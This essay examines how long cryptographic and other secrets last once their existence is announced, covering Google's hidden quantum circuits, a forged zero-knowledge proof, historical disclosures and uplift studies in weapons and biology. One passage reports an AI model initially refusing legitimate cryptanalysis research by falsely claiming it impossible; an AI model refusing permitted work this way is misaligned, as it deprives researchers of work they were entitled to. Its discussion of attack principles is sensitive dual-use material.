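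Before any of this became public, Yu Yu, a cryptographer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told *Nature* that a company that found a practical attack should announce that the algorithm exists, withhold the details, and give the world a grace period to move to safer systems. This is coordinated disclosure adapted to mathematics, with the public in place of the software company. To be useful, the announcement would have to name the scheme that people should leave, which the agencies did not do. But every capable laboratory would then also know which problem was worth attacking, and that a solution existed.

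## Can an insight stay secret once others know it exists?

Let R again be the time an opponent needs to work out an attack from a warning. If R is a few days, an answerer that admits a cipher is weak but refuses to explain why has given away almost everything, as people who see no line between principle and recipe would expect. If R is decades, withholding the details still protects users for a long time. Those who favour publication mostly expect R to be short.

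The fullest test so far began in March 2026, when Google Quantum AI announced a quantum attack that needs far fewer resources than earlier ones to break a widely used kind of cryptography. It published a proof that it had the central part of the attack but kept the design secret.

### Google's hidden circuits

Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web traffic, electronic passports and the signatures that authorise payments in Bitcoin and Ethereum. It uses a rule for adding two points on a curve to get a third. A user picks a secret whole number k, uses a shortcut to add together k copies of a fixed public point, and publishes the result. Nobody has published a practical way to recover k on an ordinary computer when the curve is well chosen, but a large enough quantum computer could recover it using Shor's algorithm.

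Adding points takes up most of that computation. On the curve that Bitcoin uses, the attack handles two 256-bit numbers in 16-bit pieces, which would take 32 additions, but shortcuts reduce this to 28. The resources needed for the whole attack therefore depend mainly on the quantum circuit for one addition, which is the list of operations that performs it. Researchers measure a circuit by how many quantum bits, or qubits, it uses as memory and how many Toffoli gates it contains. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and it is slow and resource-intensive on real hardware.

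In 2025 Craig Gidney of Google found a way to run the attack with about a tenth of the computing resources. He had published similar improvements before, but this time he met objections, as he recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). He thought it unlikely that a machine able to run the attack would be built within a few years, but he put the chance above 10%. If one were, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography in time. The compromise was to publish the resources the attack needs without its design.

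In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argued that defenders need accurate estimates of the resources an attack would require, because people who overestimate them may wait too long to prepare. But they also thought an unsupported estimate could do harm, since a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. They wanted outsiders to be able to check the figures without seeing the circuits. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other research teams to allow the same kind of check.

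### How outsiders could check a circuit they could not see

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and prints the total. A proof can show that someone ran the program and it printed 5, without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

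In Google's proof the secret input was the circuit, and the public program did four things.

1. It computed a hash of the circuit, which tied Google to one particular design.
2. It used the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 random test inputs.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and stopped with an error if an answer was wrong.
4. It counted the qubits and gates and confirmed that they stayed below stated limits.

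Special software then produced a short proof that this exact program had run to the end on some input. Anyone who checks the proof learns the verdict, the limits and the hash, but not the circuit.

The test inputs depended on the circuit, so Google could not choose easy ones. A cheat could make harmless changes to a faulty circuit to get a new set of tests, and repeat this until one set happened to miss the errors. But a circuit that fails on 1% of inputs passes all 9,024 tests with probability

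0.99⁹⁰²⁴ ≈ 2⁻¹³⁰,

so the cheat would need about 2¹³⁰ attempts. Rarer errors might escape, but Shor's method tolerates them. An ordinary computer cannot simulate most large quantum circuits. It could simulate these because they belong to a restricted class whose effect on any single input is easy to follow.

The proof covers one point addition, not the whole attack, as the cryptography consultancy Symbolic Software pointed out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress*. It also does not cover Google's estimate that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a key in minutes. Symbolic Software still advised clients to design new systems to resist quantum computers, but it objected to making such proofs the normal standard of evidence. Outsiders could confirm the claim but could not study the circuit, improve it or find mistakes in the reasoning around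 it.

About two weeks after Google's announcement, the security company Trail of Bits published its own proof, which appeared to beat Google's on every measure. The reported circuit used no Toffoli gates. The result came from two bugs the company had found in Google's checking program, not from a quantum breakthrough.

The program looked up each operation's code twice, first to decide which counter to raise and then to decide what to do. It did not check that the codes were valid, and a carefully chosen invalid code made it perform a Toffoli operation without counting it. The program also failed to check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits. When all three qubits of a Toffoli gate were the same, the program reset that qubit to zero, which a real quantum computer's gates cannot do because they must be reversible. Trail of Bits used both bugs to make a design with almost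 six million Toffoli gates appear to have none.

Google fixed the program, and Google's own claims remained valid. The forgery shows that an outsider who accepts such a proof trusts the checking software as well as the mathematics. Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published that software.

Trail of Bits also learned something from the circuit sizes Google had announced. The step in adding points that takes the most resources is a kind of division. Earlier quantum versions of one common division method used an extra qubit for each of about 512 steps so that the circuit could run backwards. A circuit using that method could be as small as Google's only if it avoided these extra qubits, so rivals could get an idea of where to look from the announced sizes.

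### Schrottenloher's reconstruction

On 1 June 2026, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published complete circuits of almost the same size. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, reports that the secret lasted 63 days. The table gives the resources needed for one point addition.

| Circuit | Date in 2026 | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
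|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits (hidden) | March | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewest gates (hidden) | March | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Trail of Bits (forged) | April | 1,164 | 0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | June | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | June | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's. Comparing the versions with the fewest gates, his need roughly 58 million gates for the 28 additions of a full attack, about 10% fewer than Google's 64 million. The best earlier design needed about 200 million gates and more than twice as many qubits.

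Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, credits his main idea to an earlier paper. The division step uses an extended form of Euclid's method for finding a shared factor of two numbers. This form normally runs two calculations side by side, one that reduces a pair of numbers and one that builds the answer in a second pair. Schrottenloher's design runs them one after the other. The first calculation records each choice it makes, such as whether to swap the numbers. The second replays that record to build the answer, reusing space freed by the first pair. For 256-bit numbers, the record takes about 543 qubits and the second pair takes 512, so the design needs at least about 1,055 qubits, plus working space.

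Google researchers had published this way of splitting the calculation in a paper on a different quantum algorithm, a few months before they announced the hidden circuits. Gidney writes that his team knew anyone could work out the secret by combining their earlier papers, and that they did not expect the secret to last the year. Quantum algorithms share parts such as adders and multipliers, so a laboratory that wants to hide a better circuit for one algorithm may also have to hide its improvements to circuits for others.

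Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher and gave three reasons to abandon the approach and "just publish openly." First, an announced secret attracts attention. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought publicity could multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. Second, knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. He cited George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. Third, a proof identifies the people who know the secret, so a government or a criminal knows whom to threaten.

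All three reasons count against announcing a secret and then keeping it. They do not by themselves favour publication over silence, since an unannounced result attracts no rivals and identifies nobody. Gidney's case for publication also depends on his view that defenders need to know what resources attacks require.

Google's experiment was not a fair test of how long a secret can last, because its main ingredient was already public. It is also hard to tell how much the announcement helped. A team of Chinese researchers released its own efficient circuit for the division step within days of Google's paper, so it must have started before the announcement. Schrottenloher, already a leading expert who had helped design an attack with very few qubits, might have reached the same result without Google's figures, though probably later.

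### What a crowd did with the published idea

Google's paper prompted a public contest called ECDSA.Fail, which opened on 30 May. More than a hundred people, most of them working with AI agents, competed to build the point-addition circuit with the lowest score, defined as the number of qubits multiplied by the average number of Toffoli gates (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026, *ECDSA.Fail*). A public program checked every entry, and anyone could copy and improve an accepted design.

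By 26 July the best score had fallen from 10.75 billion to about 1.5 billion. Google's figure was just under 3 billion. The contest's rules made the task slightly easier than the one Google had solved, so Long and colleagues also adapted the winning circuit to a full attack. That version needs 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million Toffoli gates, both still below Google's figures. They caution that the teams counted resources differently.

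The contest is weaker evidence about whether AI agents can rediscover a hidden idea. Its public record contains no sign that an agent independently applied the record-and-replay idea to elliptic curves. Entries used it only after Schrottenloher's paper came out, and agents then improved on it quickly. But the paper came out two days after the contest opened, when few people had joined, so agents had little time to find the idea themselves.

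Later work suggests that an AI system can also find new ideas for this problem. In October, researchers at Anthropic, Harvard and the company QuEra reported that Claude Mythos 5 had worked on the division step for 53 hours with only occasional encouragement. According to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, the model found a way to recover each choice from the numbers themselves, so the circuit didn't need to store a record of it. One resulting design used 12% more qubits than the smallest earlier one but 17 times fewer gates. The study was a preprint and had not been peer reviewed. It suggests that many more people and companies will be able to search for the next such secret, but it doesn't show how long Google's would have lasted against such a system, because many good circuits were already public by then.

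### Secrets that followed an announcement

In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which converts website names into numerical addresses. When a DNS server requested an address, it accepted the first reply containing the right 16-bit number, so an attacker could try to guess that number before the real reply arrived. After a failed guess, the server usually stored the correct address, and the attacker had to wait hours for another chance. Kaminsky saw that the attacker could avoid this wait by requesting a series of nonexistent names, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each request gave the attacker a new chance to guess, and one successful forged reply could redirect all of example.com.

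Software companies released a joint patch on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw before his talk on 6 August. On 21 July Thomas Dullien, who wrote under the name Halvar Flake, published a guess that was largely right. The same day a company that knew the details accidentally posted a full explanation. Working exploit code was public within two days. The secret had lasted 13 days, even though DNS was an old and familiar system. But besides knowing that a flaw existed, researchers could see that the patch made servers vary a second number in each request, which showed that the attack involved forged replies.

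The 2017 disclosure of ROCA, a flaw in Infineon chips, gave away even more. The discoverers announced the flaw on 16 October and held back the full method for about two weeks, but they also released a tool for detecting affected keys. An ordinary RSA key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10 when divided by 11, but a key from these chips always left 1 or 10. Similar patterns for other small primes revealed how the chips generated their secret primes. The flaw's name was also a clue, because ROCA stands for "Return of Coppersmith's Attack", after a 1996 method for factoring a number when part of a factor is known. On 5 November Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange published *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017), which describes how they rebuilt the attack from the limited disclosure.

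When Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published pairs of inputs with the same MD5 hash in August 2004, they did not explain how they had found them. But anyone could learn a lot from the pairs by running MD5 on both inputs and seeing how the small difference between them spread and then cancelled out. Philip Hawkes, Michael Paddon and Gregory Rose published a detailed analysis of the pattern in October. In March 2005 Vlastimil Klima described his own method, which found a collision in about eight hours on a notebook computer. Wang and Hongbo Yu's full account appeared at about the same time.

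The shortest-lived secret was the title of Anthropic's lattice paper, which Michael DeBono guessed and checked against its hash in November 2026. Cryptographers already knew the rough subject; NPR reports that news of the result had spread among them after a mid-month workshop at MIT. Aaronson credits Charles Hoskinson with posting the hash, while The Block's *Cryptographer says forthcoming Anthropic result does not appear to affect Bitcoin* (2026) credits Nadim Kobeissi. The Block hashed the guessed title itself and confirmed that it matched. Aaronson links to Hoskinson's post and to the one announcing the answer, and the time codes in their URLs show that they were posted a little over ten hours apart.

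Google had also published a hash of its hidden circuit, but nobody could have guessed the circuit from it, because there are too many possible lists of 17 million operations. Hoskinson could have protected the title by adding a long random string before hashing it. The title did not contain the method, and Anthropic released the papers later the same day, so nobody knows how long cryptographers would have needed to find the algorithm from the title alone.

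### Secrets that nobody announced

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret far longer. It is a general way to attack ciphers that work in rounds, such as AES and its predecessor DES. Such a cipher typically mixes key bits into the message with the XOR operation, written ⊕, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. If an attacker encrypts two messages x and y under the same key k, then

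(x ⊕ k) ⊕ (y ⊕ k) = x ⊕ y.

The key cancels out, so this step leaves the difference between the messages unchanged. The attacker can predict how the difference is likely to change in the other steps and recover parts of the key by comparing those predictions with many encrypted pairs.

IBM's researchers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, while they were designing DES, and chose the cipher's substitution tables to resist it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique about 16 years later, in 1990. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, one of the designers of DES, explained that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because giving the reasons behind the tables would have revealed the technique.

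Outsiders had a clue for most of that time. The DES tables were public, and cryptographers knew that IBM and the NSA would not explain them. Like the MD5 pairs, the tables were produced with the hidden method. People who studied the MD5 pairs knew they were looking at the result of an attack, but many who studied the tables wrongly suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. The hidden design rules in fact made the cipher stronger.

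In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that public-key cryptography was possible in principle, meaning that two people could exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. His argument relied on lookup tables far too large to build, so it gave his colleagues no practical method. In late 1973 a colleague described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency. Cocks found essentially the RSA scheme in an evening.

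GCHQ kept both discoveries secret until 1997, but outsiders found them in the 1970s, and after that the secrecy hid only GCHQ's claim to have been first. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, six to seven years after Ellis had it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had RSA by April 1977, about three and a half years after Cocks found his method.

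Both groups started from a statement of what a public-key cipher should do, without a practical example. GCHQ took nearly four years to get from there to RSA, while three academics got there about five months after Diffie and Hellman's paper appeared in November 1976. A larger pool of readers may explain the difference, since the problem went unsolved at GCHQ until someone with the right training heard of it. But this is one comparison, and the difference could be luck.

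Companies can still keep an unannounced result quiet for a while. Anthropic shared its attack on HAWK with the scheme's designers in June 2026, and with US government and industry partners before publishing it as planned on 28 July.

### What separates long secrets from short ones

| Secret | What outsiders knew | How long the rest stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the lattice paper, 2026 | Its hash and rough subject | About 10 hours |
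| Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008 | That it existed, and the patch | 13 days |
| ROCA, 2017 | Which keys were weak, and the name of the method | At most 20 days |
| Google's circuits, 2026 | Their sizes, with a proof | 63 days |
| MD5 collisions, 2004 | Finished examples | 2 months for an analysis, under 7 for a working method |
| HAWK attack, 2026 | Nothing | 4 to 8 weeks, until its planned release |
| Cocks's cipher, 1973 | Nothing | About 3½ years |
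| Ellis's idea, 1970 | Nothing | 6 to 7 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis, by 1974 | That DES had secret design rules | About 16 years |

Every secret whose existence was announced came out less than seven months later, while the three that lasted for years were unannounced. But each announcement also gave researchers a patch, a test for weak keys, finished examples or exact sizes, so these cases cannot show how fast people would work knowing only that a solution existed.

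The number of people able to search also grew. In the early 1970s very few people outside governments worked on ciphers. By 2008 thousands of security researchers could examine DNS, and by 2026 people without specialist training could set AI agents to work on a quantum circuit. All the secrets that lasted for years date from the earlier period, so the table can't show how much they lasted because of silence and how much because there were few rivals.

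Whether the ingredients are already public also seems to matter. Google's team had already published the main idea behind its circuits, Coppersmith's method was 21 years old when ROCA appeared, and everything needed for Kaminsky's attack was in the public description of DNS. Differential cryptanalysis, by contrast, required a new way of looking at ciphers. Yet RSA was built from centuries-old number theory, and people had lacked only the idea of a cipher with a public key. Published ingredients can go unused for a long time if nobody knows what they are for, and people can learn that from an announcement of the problem they solve.

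If R is about two months, keeping the details secret can still protect software, but it adds little protection for a cipher that takes 20 years to replace. Google's attack differs in that it also requires a quantum computer that does not yet exist, so nobody could have used the circuits during the two months they stayed hidden.

### What the knowledge that a solution exists is worth

A made-up example shows why a bare announcement can matter. Assume that 2% of cryptographic schemes have a break that a search would find, that each search costs $100,000, and that a search always finds the break if there is one. Someone who picks schemes at random needs 50 searches on average for one success, at a cost of

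$100,000 ÷ 0.02 = $5,000,000.

Someone who knows which scheme is breakable needs only one search, which costs $100,000. On these assumptions, the name of the scheme is worth $4.9 million, even though it includes no information about how the attack works.

If a search finds only half the breaks that exist, both costs double and the ratio between them stays at 50. That ratio is 1 divided by the proportion of breakable schemes, so an announcement helps most when schemes of that kind are almost never breakable. An announcement that doesn't name the scheme, like the US agencies' statement about unnamed weaknesses, helps less. If exactly one scheme out of 50 is breakable, finding it by trying them in turn takes 25.5 searches on average and costs $2.55 million.

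The assumed figures are fairly close to some real ones. Anthropic estimated that its attacks on HAWK and on shortened AES each cost roughly $100,000 in computing, but this leaves out any failed searches on other schemes. In CryptanalysisBench, AI models found new design flaws in two (1.4%) of 142 schemes without a known practical attack, presumably for far less than $100,000 per scheme. They might have found more with a larger budget.

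The example also assumes that people would search as hard without the announcement, and they may not. Claude Mythos Preview at first refused to try to improve attacks on AES, claiming this was impossible. Anthropic's researcher sent it a few short messages, containing no mathematics, that told it to look for new, publishable ideas and not to switch to an easier cipher. After about three more days, it found the idea behind the improved attack. The researcher did not know that a better attack existed, so the messages were only encouragement. A credible announcement could similarly encourage everyone with a capable AI system. However, this is a single case, and the model might have succeeded anyway after enough attempts.

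### Missing cases and a possible experiment

The historical cases are a biased sample. Secrets that nobody has revealed or rediscovered cannot appear in the table, and they may include the longest-lived ones. Short cases are probably overrepresented, because people like to retell quick reconstructions and rarely publish failed attempts. For example, Dantzig is famous for solving open problems he mistook for homework, but there is no record of how many students made the same mistake and failed.

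Some claims of a hidden attack have not led to a reconstruction. In 2013 the journalist Jacob Appelbaum wrote that the NSA could break the RC4 cipher in real time. Researchers have since published better attacks on RC4, but none that works in real time. The method may be hard to find, or the claim may have been false. Google's proof removed that kind of doubt about its circuits, which may have made rivals more willing to spend time on the problem.

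The table also counts only public rediscoveries. An intelligence agency that rebuilt Google's circuits in April would have had no reason to say so. The times are therefore upper limits on how long a secret was safe from a capable opponent, and the true times could be much shorter.

An experiment with AI systems could measure how much it helps to know that an attack exists. Researchers would need schemes whose attacks appeared after the systems' training ended, so that the systems could not recall them. They would tell one group of systems nothing, tell a second that a practical attack exists, and tell a third its size or cost as well. Some of the announcements would have to be false, to show how much effort a mistaken claim wastes. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% with reasonable confidence would take about 200 attempts in each group. At $100,000 per attempt, comparing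 two groups would cost $40 million, so the researchers would probably start with easier schemes and shorter searches.

To study long-kept secrets, laboratories and agencies could register each unannounced finding by publishing a hash of the finding and a random string, which would keep anyone from guessing the contents. When they revealed a finding, or someone else published it, anyone could see how long it had stayed hidden. The register would have to include findings that nobody rediscovered. Even an anonymous entry would reveal that somebody had found something, so entries would need to be routine enough that a new one attracted no attention.

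## Which other fields share the property

Most of the secrets compared so far concerned ciphers, software and circuits, where a finished attack is usually text that a computer can run. People would also ask a superhuman answerer about tax, markets, medicine and weapons, and a rule that fails for ciphers could still work well for some of those. Whether it does depends on which of the four barriers remain once a reader understands the idea: materials and equipment, tacit skill, facts about the target, and computation or engineering.

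### Machine-learning research

Machine-learning research resembles cryptanalysis because its methods are also programs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the method it had used to train a language model called R1 to reason. The method was to let the model attempt each problem many times, check the answers automatically, and make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely.

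The central calculation is short too. Give each attempt a reward r of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, then score it as

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

using the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem. If two of eight attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt scores about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and that of low-scoring ones less likely. If six of the eight are right, a right attempt scores only about 0.6, so the model learns most from rare successes on hard problems.

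Within a week Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues released TinyZero, which reproduced the effect in a small model for less than $30. Their model learned to solve puzzles by combining given numbers to reach a target, and it began to check and revise its own attempts. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's training at $294,000, on top of about $5.6 million for the model it started from. R1 could solve competition mathematics and programming problems, while TinyZero could do little beyond its puzzles. The remaining barrier to the full result was therefore the large amount of computation it required.

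Pan's team had DeepSeek's formulas and free training software as well as the idea, so their speed does not show that the idea alone would have been enough. OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 provides a closer test, because OpenAI disclosed little about the training except that it used reinforcement learning, the general name for learning from rewards. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, though it may have started work before the announcement.

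Computing costs also fall. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimated that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019, and in early 2026 he reported training a model of similar ability for about $73. An idea that only a large company can use today may be within a student's budget in seven years, although by then the leading companies will probably be training much larger models.

### Master-keyed locks

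In many offices and dormitories, each person's key opens one door, while a master key opens all of them. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Labs, found a weakness in these locks by treating them as if they were ciphers. *Cryptology and Physical Security* (Blaze, 2002) showed that someone with access to one such lock and its key can make the master key. Although the lock is a physical object, this takes no special skill and no equipment beyond a few blank keys and a metal file.

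The main remaining barrier is access to a lock and its key, which every tenant or employee already has. An outsider would also struggle to choose a target, because a lock's appearance usually doesn't show whether it belongs to a master system. Some manufacturers restrict the sale of blank keys, but Blaze warned in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability* (2003) that this may only appear to offer protection, since other suppliers sell many of the restricted blanks and making one is often not hard.

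Blaze first told the lock industry, the police and security specialists privately, then published when he saw signs that the details were already circulating among criminals. *Keep it secret, stupid!* (Blaze, 2003) describes the angry letters locksmiths sent him afterward, most of which complained both that everyone already knew the method and that it was too dangerous to publish. People told him the trade had known of it for more than fifty years without warning customers. Lock designs that resist the attack existed but sold poorly, and Blaze thought this was because buyers did not know they needed them.

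Secrecy seems to have worked badly here. It kept the weakness from the people who could have bought better locks, while burglars and curious students kept rediscovering it. Repair was also slow, because the only complete fix was to replace the locks or give up master keys. In both respects the attack, though it involves filing metal, is closer to a broken cipher than to a software flaw.

### Loopholes, trading strategies and persuasion

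In tax law, a one-sentence description of a loophole is sometimes enough to use it. Savings in a US Roth retirement account grow free of tax, and the law bars people with high incomes from paying into one directly. But since 2010 it has let people of any income convert a traditional retirement account into a Roth account. A high earner can therefore pay into a traditional account and convert it soon afterwards, which accountants call the backdoor Roth. The process involves filling in a few forms. The main barrier depends on the saver, who may owe tax on part of the conversion if they hold other money in traditional accounts.

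An authority can decide afterwards that a more elaborate tax scheme never worked, whereas no court can undo the reading of a secret message. In 2000 the US Internal Revenue Service declared a family of tax shelters nicknamed Son of BOSS invalid, and by 2005 it had collected more than $3 billion from people who had used them. Britain has also required promoters of certain kinds of schemes to report them to the tax authority since 2004, so that it learns about them early. This is somewhat like coordinated disclosure, except that reporting is mandatory.

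A trading strategy can be just as short. In 1993 the economists Narasimhan Jegadeesh and Sheridan Titman reported that, from 1965 to 1989, buying the US shares that had done best over the previous six months and selling those that had done worst earned about 12% a year. Anyone with price records and enough money could follow that sentence. But such a strategy loses value as more people use it, because early buyers push up the prices later ones pay.

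In a 2016 paper, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff measured how far returns fell for 97 published ways of predicting share returns. Compared with the original data, average returns were 26% lower in the period after that data ended but before publication, which suggests that part of each pattern may have been chance. After publication they were 58% lower than in the original data. McLean and Pontiff attributed the extra drop mostly to investors who had learned from the papers. An answerer that explained such a strategy to everyone would make it less profitable for each of them, whereas an attack on a cipher works equally well however many people use it, until somebody replaces the cipher.

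In persuasion, the barrier to using an insight is mostly skill. In deep canvassing, a campaigner asks a voter about their own experiences and listens without judging them, instead of reciting arguments. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported in 2016 that 56 canvassers in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months through conversations of about ten minutes. But the canvassers were trained, and nobody can learn from a summary of the principle how to respond to a hostile stranger.

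In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested several persuasion techniques by instructing AI systems to use them in political conversations with people in Britain. Telling a system to use deep canvassing made it less persuasive than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to supply plenty of facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive. The comparison with Miami is loose, because the topics differed and nobody met face to face, but it suggests that a technique that works for trained people can fail for a system that has only its description. The more effective instruction was also shorter, and anyone with a chatbot could copy it. Users need less skill when the AI system holds the conversation, so skill is becoming less of a barrier.

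### The Nth Country Experiment

Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a field in which the principle is public but building the thing remains hard. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a country would need: nuclear material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, computers, money, institutions able to manage a huge construction project, and somewhere to test the result. A design on paper meets only part of these needs, and the US government once tried to find out how hard it was to produce one.

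In spring 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from published sources alone. A third, Robert Selden, joined the following year, and Pipkorn later left. None of them had worked on weapons. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the question of which country would be next to get the bomb. Laboratory staff could discuss the work with them only in writing, because a surprised look might have given something away.

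The physicists finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work. National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, reports that their design was detailed enough for a machine shop to make the device. Dobson later said that a senior weapons designer had told them its power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. Nobody built it. The physicists named knowing that it could be done as one advantage they had over the wartime scientists who made the first bomb.

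The project estimated that a country would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, then several hundred staff and about $10 million a year to run them. Producing the nuclear material was the largest expense. According to the National Security Archive, access to that material is still the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons.

The experiment does not show that anybody could produce such a design. James Frank, the laboratory's editor of the project report, doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three physicists could also use Livermore's computers. They judged that they could not credibly design a thermonuclear weapon, the more powerful kind, without testing it, so the gap differed even between two types of bomb.

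### Tacit knowledge in weapons work

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the strongest case that building nuclear weapons takes skill as well as material. It draws on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that much of the necessary knowledge exists in people rather than in words, equations or diagrams. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, that knowledge would fade, and nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been uninvented. A later programme would have to reinvent part of the work.

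The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment were newcomers who managed without a teacher, which seems to conflict with this. But they only had to satisfy experts on paper, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi were considering everything involved in making weapons that work. Frank, who had designed weapons, told officials that even stolen blueprints might convey only some basic facts, and that transferring understanding was much harder.

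Historical delays are uncertain evidence for either side. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the American bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy, four years later. It spent part of that time relearning skills, but it also had to find uranium and build a reactor. We cannot tell from the date of the test how much of the delay came from each.

A better example comes from the United States, which had the materials and the money. In the 2000s it needed to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish an old warhead. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the weapons agency had kept few records of how to make it, and that almost all the experienced staff had retired or left. Los Alamos scientists later explained that even the original makers had not known everything that made their process work. Even careful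 records would therefore have lacked those details.

In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, Ritchie (2023) argued that states could make it harder to return to nuclear weapons by letting the relevant skills erode and dismantling the network of materials and institutions. An answerer could work against part of this strategy by reconstructing lost knowledge from theory, perhaps including details the original workers never understood.

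### If nuclear weapons had been easy

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would have happened if people could have released nuclear energy with a piece of metal, some glass and a battery. In this imaginary case, which he called "easy nukes", the materials would have been easy to get, and a person who learned the right arrangement could have destroyed a city. Known physics rules this out, but nobody could have been sure of that before scientists had done the relevant work.

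Bostrom imagines the physicist Leo Szilard discovering this and begging his colleagues to stay silent. The real Szilard, who had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, did ask colleagues in 1939 not to publish related measurements. Several agreed, but their silence caused only a short delay, because Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published its results that spring. In the real world, publication did limited harm because anyone building a bomb still had to obtain fissile material.

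The example shows that an answerer cannot assume a field is safe just because it is physical. The real fission principle and the imaginary one are about equally short, and a system could not tell from the wording which one a private person could use. To apply the proposed rule safely, the answerer would have to know what else the reader would need to use the principle. The thought experiment does not show how likely such a discovery is, because Bostrom made up the physics.

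### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biology has some direct evidence on how much instructions help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025, on five tasks that together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of the time with their safety filters switched off.

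The main test was completing all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups could search for published instructions, yet more than 90% of each failed. In this field, a person can have access to the recipe and still be far from the result, so the hardest part comes well after the point where a rule would separate principles from recipes.

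The AI models appeared to help with some of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in keeping human cells alive, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis designed after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

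Some of the problems came from poor information rather than a lack of practised skill. For DNA assembly, the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. A superhuman answerer would presumably make fewer of those mistakes. Cell culture, which experts had thought of as a skill learned from a mentor, also turned out easier than they had expected. Still, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how a careful worker moves and what healthy cells look like.

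The trial was too small for firm conclusions. Its designers had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested. On the other hand, the researchers removed obstacles that a person starting outside a laboratory would face, by supplying the laboratory and materials, simplifying some tasks, and not asking anyone to join the steps into one project.

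### Chemistry and the designed-protein study

Chemistry has the same division between computation and physical work. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who normally used AI to search for medicines, reported that their software had listed 40,000 possible toxic molecules in under six hours, none of which they made. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that laboratory tests are still needed to learn whether a designed protein or molecule works.

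The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how much work can remain even after that. Richard Danzig and colleagues found in 2011 that the cult had trained chemists and plenty of money, yet never got its planned large-scale production working, and that its biological programme failed altogether. The cult still killed more than ten people in the Tokyo subway in 1995, so a barrier that prevents mass production may not prevent a smaller attack.

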